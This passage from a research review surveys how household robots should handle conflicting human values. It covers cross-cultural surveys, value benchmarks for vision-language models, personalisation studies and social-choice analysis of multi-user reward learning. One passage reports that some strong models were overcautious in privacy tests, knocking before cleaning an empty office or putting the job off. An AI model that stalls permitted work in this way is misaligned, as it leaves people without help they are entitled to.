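| | Answers tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10.0% |
| Ordering groceries without details such as how to pay | Asks the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 | 5.2% |
| | Looks in the purchase history | 3.72 | 4.47 | 3.7% |
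| Somebody walks towards it on the wrong side of a hallway | Keeps to its side | 2.65 | 3.34 | 4.1% |
| | Moves over to accommodate them | 5.61 | 4.64 | 8.8% |

In a sixth scenario, the robot has witnessed an accident that may be its owner's fault, and a third party is investigating. Li and colleagues gave only combined ratings for the two countries for this scenario. Participants rated providing evidence only when the owner instructs it at 5.40, always telling the truth at 4.71, and providing evidence only when it favours the owner at 3.95. Americans rated truthfulness at 4.70 when the owner was not at fault and 3.99 when the owner was. All participants answered as the robot's owner, and the other party to the accident would probably have rated these options differently.

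### Country and circumstances

Nationality explained only 1.5% to 10% of the variation in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the averages differ reliably. In the bathroom scenario, if the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen American will be keener than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent for the robot to go straight in about 61% of the time.

Respondents in the two countries also had the same favourite action in three of the five scenarios: telling the owner about the allergy, asking about the groceries and moving over in the hallway. Their favourites differed in the outfit and bathroom scenarios, and Chinese respondents preferred knocking in the bathroom scenario by only 0.23 points.

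Some details of the scenarios mattered more than nationality. In the bathroom scenario, people were more willing to let the robot in for a fire than for a burst pipe, and this difference explained 10.3% of the variation. Chinese respondents preferred tact about the owner's outfit or a friend's but honesty about a stranger's, by 5.61 to 4.47, so a robot that was always tactful in China would go against their preferences. Americans didn't make this distinction.

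The 39% for doing nothing about the allergy is the exception, and it may reflect a disagreement about facts. Li and colleagues point out that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. Someone who thinks an allergy causes only a mild rash can care about guests as much as someone who thinks it causes a medical emergency. Li and colleagues described the allergy as slight to some respondents and severe to others, but did not report whether this changed the gap between the countries.

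The samples are another reason for caution. The American respondents were 41 years old on average and about half were men, while the Chinese respondents were 31 on average and 64% were women. Both groups came from websites that pay people to answer surveys. The comparisons are not adjusted for age or sex, so some of the gap could be generational. Li and colleagues also reported only the six scenarios they found most informative, and the other nine may well show smaller differences.

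### Blame for holding back

A robot that does nothing about the allergy follows Russell's suggestion to err on the side of inaction, but people may judge it more harshly than they would a person who did the same. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, tested this with a story set in a coal mine, where a runaway train is about to kill four miners. A repair worker can save them by opening a chute, but this will drop another miner to his death. The repair worker was human in half of the stories and a robot in the other half.

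The main experiment compared 712 Japanese students with 422 American adults. Before learning what the repair worker did, both groups judged whether opening the chute was morally permissible.

| Who opens the chute | Permissible, US | Permissible, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 56.8% | 39.7% |
| A robot | 54.8% | 50.6% |

The Japanese students were more permissive toward the robot than toward a person, while the Americans judged the two similarly. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that people in Japan find it harder to accept one person sacrificing another because they tend to keep the same relationships for life, and that this doesn't apply to a robot.

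People in both countries assigned blame similarly. When the chute stayed shut, they blamed the robot about two-thirds more than the human (average scores of 23.7 and 14.3). When the chute opened, they blamed the two almost equally (42.4 and 41.2). The difference was not statistically significant among the Americans alone, but earlier American studies had found it too. An experiment that gave 503 Japanese adults a less gruesome version of the story had the same result.

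This is some evidence against treating inaction as a neutral choice for a robot. But opening the chute still attracted more blame than leaving it shut, so a designer who cared only about avoiding blame would build a robot that left it shut. The results also exclude the 19% of Japanese and 25% of American participants in the robot condition who rejected the idea of judging the robot morally, for example because it only follows its program. Nobody knows whether people judge a robot at a dinner table the same way they judge one in a mine.

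### How much initiative to allow

In the grocery scenario, Chinese respondents were more willing than Americans to let the robot find the missing details itself. Li and colleagues concluded that Chinese people generally see robots as more autonomous, while Americans see them as machines that should follow rules and orders.

An earlier study of Koreans and Americans suggests the opposite. In *Cultural Design of Domestic Robots* (2012), Lee, Sung and colleagues asked 20 people in each country to create a picture of their ideal home robot and explain it. Both groups mainly wanted help with cleaning and cooking. But many of the Koreans wanted a robot that would answer briefly, report on its chores and never start a conversation. Six drew buttons on its body and five drew a remote control. The Americans wanted robots that could act independently, and five of them wanted the robot to learn their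 habits.

Some of the contrasts came from people's circumstances. An American's security robot carried a gun, which would be illegal in Korea. Most people there live in blocks of flats with guards, so they have less use for a robot that protects the building. The Korean security robots looked after children instead.

Makers of smart-home devices already have to guess when help becomes intrusion. For *From Rights to Rites* (2026), Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues interviewed 33 people who work on Amazon's Alexa, Google's Nest and Microsoft's platform for connected devices, mostly on products for India and Britain. Interviewees described devices that worked as designed but that households found disrespectful. The same behaviour could seem caring in one setting and intrusive in another. Some interviewees treated a customer's long silence as a sign of discomfort. Their teams also limited what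 a device could do without permission and made its actions reversible, a default that would also keep a tidying robot from throwing out a box of old letters.

These interviews record what makers believe about their customers, unchecked against the customers' own views. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite earlier research that unprompted help tends to seem attentive in collectivist cultures and invasive in individualist ones. The Korean drawings don't fit this pattern, since Korea is usually considered collectivist.

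The contradiction is not surprising with samples this small. Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020) reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots in *Social Robots on a Global Stage* and warned that mixed methods and low statistical power make the results hard to generalise. Asking people about their own values may work better than sorting them by country. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) cites a finding by Marchesi and colleagues that a person's own cultural values predict how much they socially include robots better than nationality does.

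### How RobotValues makes its dilemmas

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) examines what models choose rather than what people want. Its benchmark, RobotValues, gives a vision-language model a picture of a home, a description of what the robot is doing there, and several possible actions that each put a different value first. For example, a woman sits crying in a hallway where somebody has spilled water, and the robot can either mop the floor before anyone slips or comfort her.

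Language models wrote nearly all of this material. Each scene starts from a real respondent to the World Values Survey, described by facts such as country, age, household size, health and job. A model then invents a situation for that person in a given room and at a given time of day. In one scene, the robot is clearing a storage area for new shelves and finds the owner absorbed in a box of mementos.

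Models then write 17 possible actions, one for each of 17 values. These values come from research on people and robots and include all ten of Li and colleagues' norms. The models also write how each person affected by an action would react to it, and use these reactions to identify the value that the action puts first. Finally, an image generator draws the scene from the robot's viewpoint.

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, filtered out implausible or inconsistent scenes, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours removing faulty pictures. Of 16,000 planned scenes, 8,707 remained, with 59,612 actions in total, or about seven per scene. Two of the researchers checked samples of around 100 items by hand. The filter's judgments matched theirs closely on the value labels, but less closely on whether a scenario was good enough to keep.

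### What the ten models chose

Han and colleagues tested ten small open models that robotics researchers use, including versions of Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason. Most have between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The team asked each model to choose the most appropriate action for each scene five times, with the options in a different order each time.

To rank values from these choices, the researchers counted each choice as a win for the chosen action's value over the value of every rejected action. If a model mops the floor, for example, safety gets one win over consideration and one over the value behind each of the other rejected actions. The Bradley–Terry model then turns these wins and losses into one score per value, as it does for pairs of video clips.

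Safety and accommodation scored highly across the models, and consideration often did too. Privacy and the security of sensitive information scored low in several. Han and colleagues find this worrying because other studies show that privacy matters to people deciding whether to use a household robot.

The ranking may partly reflect how the scenes were made. Every scene's list of actions initially included one meant to protect privacy, whether or not much privacy was at stake. In a hallway with a wet floor and a crying woman, a model could sensibly choose a different action. The scores show that the models seldom put privacy first, but not whether they should do so more often, because nobody recorded what people would choose in these scenes.

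### Telling a model to choose differently

A poor default would matter less if owners could change it. Han and colleagues therefore told each model which value to put first and checked whether it picked an action labeled with that value. They separated requests that matched the model's usual choice from requests that conflicted with it. The table shows four of the ten models, including the best and the worst at following the conflicting requests.

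| Model | Correct when the request matched its default | Correct when the request conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8% | 18.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 76.3% | 19.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% | 24.6% |
| Random choice | about 35% | about 20% |

The ten models scored between 13.4% and 24.6% on conflicting requests, and six of them did worse than random choice. A model can score this low without guessing, because the default action is always wrong in these cases, and a model that ignored the request and stuck to its default would score zero. The models sometimes responded to the request, but about four times in five they chose an action that didn't fit it.

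One reason is that the models often failed to recognise which value an action served. But even when a model could name the value, it chose the right action in only 16% to 29% of conflicting cases. When the researchers replaced a general norm such as safety with a description specific to the scene, such as protecting an item with an allergy label, all ten models improved, though the best reached only 31%. An owner of a robot that uses one of these models would therefore get better results by mentioning the allergy than by asking for more safety.

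Training helped far more than wording. After Han and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 70% of the scenes, its accuracy on conflicting requests in scenes it had not seen rose from 18% to 78%. So the weakness is not a fixed limit of small models, and a company with suitable training examples could probably reduce it.

But the new scenes came from the same process as the training scenes, so the model may have partly learned how GPT-5.4-mini assigns labels. The gain was much smaller on a separate set of written questions about values, where accuracy rose from 48% to 53.5%.

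These results have other limits. The pictures are synthetic, and models supplied both the reactions and the value labels, so the response attributed to a 53-year-old woman in Libya is a language model's guess. The tested models also picked from a list, but a robot in a real hallway would have to notice the water and think of mopping it up itself. Han and colleagues left out general-purpose commercial models such as ChatGPT, and found it too slow and expensive to run one of Google DeepMind's robotics planners on every scene. A home robot with a larger planner might be much easier to steer.

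### Larger models and people's ratings

Tests that use ratings from real people suggest that larger models have problems with privacy too. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in simulated homes, offices and public places. In one set of tests, the models chose how to carry out a task when people were busy, alone or absent. The correct answer was the action that people had rated highest on average in an earlier benchmark, *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025).

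No model chose people's favourite action more than 65% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 64% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45%. When the task was to bring somebody a glass of water, nine of ten models chose to talk to the person, even if the person was on the phone. Some of the stronger models also made the opposite mistake of being too cautious, and knocked before cleaning an empty office or put the job off.

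A harder set of tests resembles the steering problem, except that the two wishes come from different people. In one example, the model hears someone say they don't want the children to see their pill bottles. Later, someone who doesn't know this asks the robot to move everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The model has to select both actions that help with the task while leaving the pill bottles alone, and reject the one that exposes them.

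Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 51% of cases, compared with 14% for random choice, and no other model family got above 30%. Gemini 3 Flash selected all three actions more than half the time. It could usually recognise sensitive objects close up, so it failed mostly because it gave more weight to the explicit command than to a wish it had only overheard. Both Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 complied more often when they reasoned before answering.

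Models can come much closer to people's judgements when somebody describes the situation in words. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) compared models with participants in three earlier studies. GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's on what a robot should communicate (0.82) and on how desirable, intentional and surprising a behaviour was (0.83). No model achieved a strong correlation on whether people judge robots differently from humans. Komatsu and colleagues' participants did judge them differently, so a planner that uses such a model might underestimate how much people resent a robot that stands by.

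### Whether models adjust to the country

Even a model that matched the average person in one country would need to behave differently in another country where the average differs. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) tested whether four models do this. The models chose whom a robot should help first, such as a distressed child or a distressed grandparent. They made 57,600 decisions, answering in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico.

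The benchmark was the Moral Machine, the online game about whom a self-driving car should spare. Its Mexican players favoured the young more strongly than its Japanese players did, so a model that tracked this difference would choose the child more often in Spanish than in Japanese. Ng and Kasneci compared countries in pairs and calculated

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that a model put in the same order as the game's players, $D$ the number it put in the opposite order, and $T$ the number of ties. A perfect match gives 1. The overall result was 0.086, which means that correct orderings outnumbered reversed ones by only about 74 in 864. Mistral Large did best with 0.315, and the other three were close to zero.

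In almost half of the tests that set a larger group against a smaller one, the models' answers showed no difference between countries. Describing local tendencies and their exceptions in the prompt was the most consistent way to bring the models' answers closer to people's. Asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the match worse.

All four models, including GPT-4o, are now old. Choices about car crashes are also a weak standard for a home robot. Ng and Kasneci present the benchmark as a description of national tendencies, not as a target.

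### Setting people and models side by side

The closest comparison between owners and robot planners comes from Li and colleagues' survey and RobotValues, because both use the same ten norms. When safety conflicts with privacy, the models' preferences look roughly like those of Americans, who wanted the robot to go straight into the bathroom. Chinese respondents slightly preferred that it knock. When efficiency conflicts with protecting personal information, the models seem to differ from both groups. People in both countries preferred the robot to ask about payment instead of searching the purchase history, but the ten models seldom put privacy or information security first.

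These comparisons are only suggestive because people and models faced different situations. The survey respondents rated each action separately and could approve of two at once, while the models had to pick one. In the survey, answering a question about groceries takes the owner a few seconds, but protecting privacy in a RobotValues scene might mean leaving water on the floor. Researchers could make the comparisons much more direct by testing the models on Li and colleagues' 15 scenarios and asking people in several countries to choose an action in a few hundred RobotValues scenes.

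A robot that matched its country's average perfectly would still have the wrong default for many owners. In the bathroom scenario, the ratings within each country had a standard deviation of nearly two points on a seven-point scale, more than twice the gap between the countries' averages. An owner who wants the robot to knock even when a pipe has burst has to be able to tell it so. The models in RobotValues mostly failed to follow requests like this, which go against the usual default of putting safety first, though one did better after being trained for it.

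## Adapting to one user and serving several at once

Most Americans in the survey by Li, Milani and colleagues would let the robot rush into the bathroom when a pipe bursts. If its owner wants it to knock first, the robot has to learn her preference rather than the general one, and remember it at the right moment. If she lives with others, it has to do the same for people who want something else.

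### Learning where one person puts things

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) gave a robot a handful of examples of where one person puts things: yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarised these as a rule (light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet) and applied it to new items, so navy socks went in the closet. The owner can read the rule and correct it. In 96 written scenarios, the method chose the right place for 91.2% of objects not in its examples, and a real robot put away 85% of objects correctly.

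People often don't follow rules as neat as those in these scenarios. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people each arrange six sets of objects in a virtual fridge, pantry or other storage space. In the fridge they analysed, one person's arrangements resembled one another less than rule-based ones did. Given five of a person's arrangements, the best program put 59% of objects where that person put them in the sixth. A version of TidyBot, which could learn from only one arrangement, matched 44%. The better program could list several acceptable places for the same kind of object. The 59% understates how useful the program would be, because people who judged the results tolerated most differences, though they objected when something irrelevant took up the vegetable drawer.

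Sometimes the robot should leave an object where it is, since some people forget about anything they can't see. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) treats whether to move an object as a separate decision. Its program relies on a small model of the user's habits and uses a language model only when the small model's prediction is uncertain.

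### Remembering a preference at the right moment

A robot asked to "bring my favourite mug" has to remember which mug that is. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tested this kind of memory by giving simulated robots the same chores twice, first with full instructions and later with a phrase they could understand only if they remembered the first time. GPT-4o completed 95% of the chores with full instructions, 85% when it needed one memory and 64% when it had to combine two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 94% to 64% and then 33%. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are probably out of date.

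Models handled single objects well, such as a favourite cup, but did badly on routines that involved several objects and places. They also tended to rely on common sense. When asked for somebody's usual afternoon refreshments, one model fetched a jug and a cup without checking its memory, and happened to be right. An owner with ordinary habits could therefore take months to notice that such a robot had learned nothing about her.

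Newer systems can fail in the opposite direction. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested software assistants and found that those that searched their records rarely had the relevant preference available when they needed it. Assistants that kept notes in a file did better, but they applied preferences in the wrong situations. A home robot that did this could be asked for silence during a work call and stay silent all weekend. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *WorldLines*, a test of long-term household assistance, that memories also go out of date. For example, a robot may remember a favourite mug that has since broken.

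### Doing the chore the way somebody wants it done

A user may also care how the robot moves. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 312 simulated tasks to test separately whether a robot finishes a chore and whether it does the chore as the user prefers. Each attempt gets a preference score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, which counts only if the robot completes the chore. The table shows results for π0.5, the strongest of the six models tested, before and after training on demonstrations of the preferences.

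| Type of preference | Example | Chore done, untrained | Preference score, untrained | Chore done, trained | Preference score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Keep away from part of the table | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Skill | Put the mug down with its handle outward | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| User profile | Use a coaster, because the owner protects surfaces | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% |

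In the top two rows, the untrained model averaged 0.25 points per completed chore. It put the mug on the table, but mostly not in the way the user wanted, although the instruction stated this preference.

Training helped a great deal in familiar surroundings, but when the researchers changed the layout, the trained model completed only 37% of chores and its preference score fell to 28%. Training on more layouts helped more than adding demonstrations in the same few layouts. The training data also included an average of more than 100 demonstrations per task, far more than an owner would provide, so companies would have to teach common preferences in advance and let owners choose among them.

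People often hint at a preference instead of stating it. If someone mentions that a mug has just come out of the microwave, the robot should pick it up by the handle. If they say guests will eat the food immediately, it should work quickly. On prompts like these, the model trained only on preferences scored 43%. Adding ordinary chores to the training data raised the score to 70%, but made the model worse at preferences about motion.

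The robot had more trouble with conflicting preferences. When two preferences were incompatible, its score fell from 63% to 48%, even though the benchmark gave credit for whichever one it satisfied better. When a preference was incompatible with the chore, the robot did the chore in 33% of trials, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 37.5%. A person would probably notice the contradiction and ask about it, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot can do that.

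Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, studied tidying, cleaning, packing and loading, each with a stated preference, such as laying everything flat on the table instead of stacking it. The planner, GPT-3.5 Turbo, learned from instructions and the user's adjustments, while a second program worked out where objects would fit. People rated pictures of the results from 0 to 10, and another program scored measurable features. Plans based only on the preference were often impractical, while those based only on physics left out what the user wanted.

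The most detailed figures come from table tidying. When applying preferences to everyday objects, the planner scored 93 with worked examples in its prompt and 89 without them. For plain boxes and cylinders, the scores were 85 and 67. One likely explanation is that the planner already had information about how people usually arrange cups and books, but not cylinders. A high score on ordinary objects is therefore weak evidence that a robot has learned from its owner.

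### Starting from a group and updating on the person

Before a robot has learned anything about a new owner, it has to start from some guess, and one candidate is the average for the owner's country. Suppose people's true ratings of an action vary around a group average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and each answer a person gives is off by an error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If both are bell-shaped, the best estimate after $n$ answers with average $\bar{x}$ is

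$$\hat\theta = \mu + \frac{n\sigma_w^2}{n\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(\bar{x} - \mu).$$

In the burst pipe example, the starting guess is each country's average rating for going straight in. Suppose the owner who wants the robot to knock always gives going straight in the lowest of the seven ratings, 1, and that $\sigma_e = 1$.

| The robot's starting guess | Before asking | After one answer | After two answers |
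|---|---|---|---|
| US average, people vary by 2 | 5.35 | 1.87 | 1.48 |
| Chinese average, people vary by 2 | 4.56 | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| US average, people vary by 0.3 | 5.35 | 4.99 | 4.69 |

After one answer, it hardly matters which country the robot started from. The robot in the bottom row has the right average for Americans but wrongly assumes that they are nearly all alike, so it treats her answer as noise. She would have to object five times before its estimate fell to the middle of the scale. This is a fair mathematical picture of a stereotype, because the group average can be accurate and the harm comes from underestimating how much people in the group differ.

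Some evidence shows when the guess helps. When Borah and colleagues asked 200 people about norms that clash with personal wishes, the country where a scene took place was the strongest measured predictor of whether they would follow the norm, while age and gender had no significant effect. So a robot helping at a formal dinner has reason to start from local etiquette. But telling six language models a person's country, age and gender brought only two of them closer to people's answers, and the others did about the same or worse. One model, Mistral, kept choosing the local norm even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it.

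A cultural guess is therefore most defensible when the robot knows nothing else, a mistake would do little harm and the person can easily correct it. For example, a robot could reasonably use one to decide whether to offer slippers at the door. Nationality was an unusually good predictor of people's views on keeping quiet about a guest's allergy, but a wrong guess there could put the guest in hospital. The home itself is often better evidence than nationality, since a row of shoes by the door suggests that this family takes them off inside.

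### Two partners and one cupboard

Suppose two partners share a kitchen. One keeps the mugs by the kettle, and the other puts them back in the cupboard. Each may be strict about this, but a program that allows several acceptable places would record both and infer that the household doesn't mind where the mugs go. The robot would then annoy one of them every day.

The robot first has to keep track of who wants what. *PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025) tested whether robots could find a particular person's belongings in more than 30 realistic simulated homes, and the robots did much worse than people. Keeping people's preferences separate would settle many apparent conflicts. For example, the robot could make one partner's tea with sugar and the other's without, and leave a teenager's desk as she likes it.

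Conflicts remain over things people share, such as cupboards, temperature and noise. Knowing why each person wants something can help resolve them. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes basing a robot's choices on interpretable features of how people organise their homes. If one partner wants the mugs within reach and the other wants a clear worktop, hooks under the shelf might satisfy both.

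Other conflicts arise because one person is responsible for another. In these cases, a robot can't determine whose preferences should prevail just by estimating everyone's accurately. It can be certain that a six-year-old wants biscuits at bedtime and still have good reason not to bring them. An adult's need for help with washing, by contrast, doesn't give her carer authority over what she watches on television.

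### Weighing reasons for and against

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, have the robot weigh people's reasons as well as their wishes. Each option and each reason is a point in a diagram, with arrows that mark which reasons support or attack what. Everything starts with a *base score* $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The program adds up the strengths of an item's supporters, subtracts those of its attackers to get $E$, and calculates the item's final strength:

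$$s = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0,\\[2ex] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Say a robot is considering whether to vacuum now, an option with a base score of 0.5. Guests are coming in an hour, which supports vacuuming with a strength of 0.8. The baby is asleep next door, which attacks it with a strength of 0.4. The net support is 0.4, so

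$$s = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.16}{1.16} \approx 0.57.$$

For the option of waiting, the two reasons swap roles and the strength is about 0.43. The robot vacuums.

Civit and colleagues consider a robot that tests older people for frailty, for example by checking their balance. When a test goes wrong, the carer and the patient may disagree about whether to repeat it.

| Situation | Repeat | Don't repeat |
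|---|---|---|
| The carer gives two reasons to repeat the test; the patient is short of time (all 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The patient then loses balance, which suggests a risk of falling | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| In another case, the carer has too many patients waiting (0.9); the patient wants an accurate result (0.7) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Some of those patients cancel, and the carer lowers 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.505 | 0.495 |

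The robot can take in a new reason immediately, without retraining, and anyone can trace which reasons made the difference. This is an advantage over a neural network trained on everyone's preferences at once. But the program treats 0.505 against 0.495 as decisive and consults people only in an exact tie. Asking them would usually be worthwhile when the margin is that small.

### Who sets the scores

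The researchers gave the two options equal base scores for fairness, and in most of their analysis they set every reason to 0.5 as well. For the waiting patients, the scores reflect how important each reason is to the person who gave it. Civit and colleagues suggest that a carer's health-related reasons might deserve higher scores because of the carer's expertise, but they warn that this could systematically favour carers at the expense of patients' autonomy.

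Drawing the arrows influences the result as much as setting the scores. In the frailty diagram, a patient who is short of time may add that she has another appointment and that a relative is waiting. Both statements support "short of time" instead of attacking the repeat directly. If each of the three scores 0.5 and nobody disputes them, their combined strength is 0.75. As three separate attacks, they would add up to 1.5. This arrangement sensibly avoids counting one complaint three times, but a patient might reasonably consider them separate complaints.

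Safety can also outweigh a person's wishes. The researchers tried every combination of reasons in which the patient wants to repeat the test, the carer doesn't and the robot has detected a risk of falling, and the patient's wish never prevailed. Many patients would be grateful for that caution, but a competent adult who understands the risk may want to take it.

Healthcare professionals and patients helped choose the reasons, but nobody has tested the method in real use yet. Someone also has to turn what people say into the diagram's reasons and arrows. A family arguing about the heating won't do that, so a language model probably would, and the diagram would then include its errors.

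### When it pays to exaggerate

In the case of the waiting patients, the carer could have got the outcome she wanted by keeping her score at 0.71 or above. Any robot that responds to how strongly people feel gives them a reason to exaggerate their feelings.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people. Each person $i$ has a private reward function $R_i$, and the robot tries to maximise a combination of these functions, such as their sum. Which combination to use is a question for social choice theory. But each person wants the robot to maximise their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

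Suppose Ines wants the living room at 21 °C and Tom wants it at 18 °C. The robot watches what each of them sets and uses the average, 19.5 °C. If Ines sets 24 instead, the average is exactly 21. In a second paper of the same name, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) derived the best misleading demonstration for a robot that matches the average of what people do. For a single number like temperature, it comes to

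$$x_i = N t_i - \sum_{j \ne i} x_j,$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $t_i$ is what person $i$ really wants and $x_j$ is what each of the others demonstrates. Tom can use the formula too, and would reply with 12. If they carry on and the dial runs from 10 to 30, they end up at its two ends and the robot chooses 20. If the dial goes down to 5, Tom gets his 18. The design of the dial then matters more than what either of them wants.

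Exaggeration doesn't always help. In a simulated grid world, a person did best by acting honestly when her tastes overlapped with the other person's, and by misleading the robot when they didn't.

To discourage lying, Fickinger and colleagues propose making people experience the results of their own demonstrations. If Ines has to sit in a room at 24 °C while the robot learns, lying makes her less comfortable. They proved that honesty is everyone's best strategy if people care enough about the direct results of their actions, compared with what the robot does later. In a vote among three people with three options, giving equal weight to the direct results and the robot's later actions cut the share of preferences for which lying helps the voter from a third to a ninth.

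In a home, people may benefit from misleading the robot. If Ines's discomfort grows in proportion to the distance from 21 °C, setting 24 °C adds 3 points of discomfort on each evening that the robot is learning and spares her 1.5 points on each evening afterwards. Two weeks of that benefit make up for a week of discomfort, and she may keep the robot for years. The robot could reduce the incentive to mislead it by continuing to learn from what people do for themselves. But this gives the least protection to people who can do little for themselves, and they may need the robot most.

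The same problem affects robots that learn from comparisons between video clips. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that, in the worst case, one person who misreports can ruin the result for everyone. They also proved that if a method always makes honesty the best choice, it may achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total for $k$ people, or a quarter in a household of four. Their compromise takes a median of people's estimated preferences, which under some further assumptions leaves little to gain from lying. If Tom wants 18 °C, a lodger wants 20 and Ines wants 21, the median is 20, and it stays there even if Ines demands 30. The method doesn't help Ines and Tom alone, because the median of two numbers is their average.

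These results assume that people care only about themselves, and most couples aren't like that. Ines may not want Tom to be too hot. But the problem can arise without anyone lying, because a resident who naturally complains loudly has the same effect on the average as one who exaggerates on purpose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that when somebody distorts the result, it harms the others.

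### The guest who never agreed

A guest can't do any of this. She didn't buy the robot, has no profile on it and can't change its settings. She may not know that it records, or that a remote operator might be looking at her through its cameras.

A household robot probably owes a guest more than safety, even though guests accept some rules of the house. They take off their shoes when the host asks, and they have no claim to decide how the towels are folded. But a guest who accepts dinner hasn't agreed to let the host's housekeeper search her handbag, and the host can't agree to it for her. It is hard to see why a robot should be allowed to do more than a housekeeper.

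Adding the guest to the robot's sum of rewards wouldn't protect her reliably. Suppose each resident gains 2 points if the robot films the evening, and the guest, who hates being filmed, loses 10. With two residents the total is −6 and the robot doesn't film, but with six it is +2 and the robot does, even though she hates it just as much. Her claim not to be filmed shouldn't depend on how many people live in the house, so it works better as a limit on what the robot may do for its owners than as a term in the sum.

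The limit could reasonably cover what concerns a guest directly: her body, her belongings, her image and what she says in confidence. If it covered everything she might dislike, a guest who finds robots creepy could stop the cooking. The robot should make it obvious when it is recording or when an operator is connected, and it should back away when she tells it to, even if she isn't on the list of users. It should also warn her about the nuts in the cake. To do that, it may need to remember her allergy, but it should delete the information when she leaves unless she wants it kept.

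A cleaner or paid carer who objects to the robot's cameras may have to choose between accepting them and losing the job, and a child who comes over to play can't meaningfully consent at all. The argument that visitors can simply leave is weakest for these people, so the robot's default settings have to protect them without their having to ask.

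## Combining conflicting preferences into one objective

A company that ships the same default settings to thousands of homes can ask many people how its robots should behave, and those people will disagree. The usual method is to pool everyone's comparisons, train one reward model on them, and train the machine to score well on that model. Chatbot developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training program normally doesn't use information about who gave which answer, so it treats a disagreement between two people as if one person had answered inconsistently.

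When people disagree, the robot's program still has to give each option a single score, which settles the disagreement. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the formulas that such programs minimise as implicit voting rules, which engineers often adopt without asking whether they are fair.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Training with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that turns score differences into choice probabilities, implicitly applies the *Borda rule*. This rule ranks each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Given unlimited comparisons and a model that can assign any score to any option, Bradley–Terry training produces exactly the Borda ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for RLHF, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*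 (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to the logician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments.

The proof is short. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer option $y$ to option $z$, and suppose that every pair comes up equally often. Training picks the scores $r$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score $r(y)$ makes no difference to the total, so the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero. Working it out gives

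$$\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

The left side is the option's Borda score, apart from a division by the number of rivals. Adding ½ to both sides, as if each option also tied with itself, turns the right side into $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ is the same function for every option. Since $f$ always rises with $t$, ranking the options by Borda score gives the same order as ranking them by reward.

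In the example of the dinner guest who may be allergic to something in the dish, the robot can interrupt and tell everyone (A), quietly tell the owner (B) or do nothing (C). Three people rank these A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. The reward model that best fits their answers scores A at 0, B at 0.31 and C at −1.24.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first option | Share the reward model predicts |
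|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model matches each option's average support but mispredicts every comparison. Average support is 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B wins even though three out of five people prefer A to B. If the engineers remove C, which nobody ranks first, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins.

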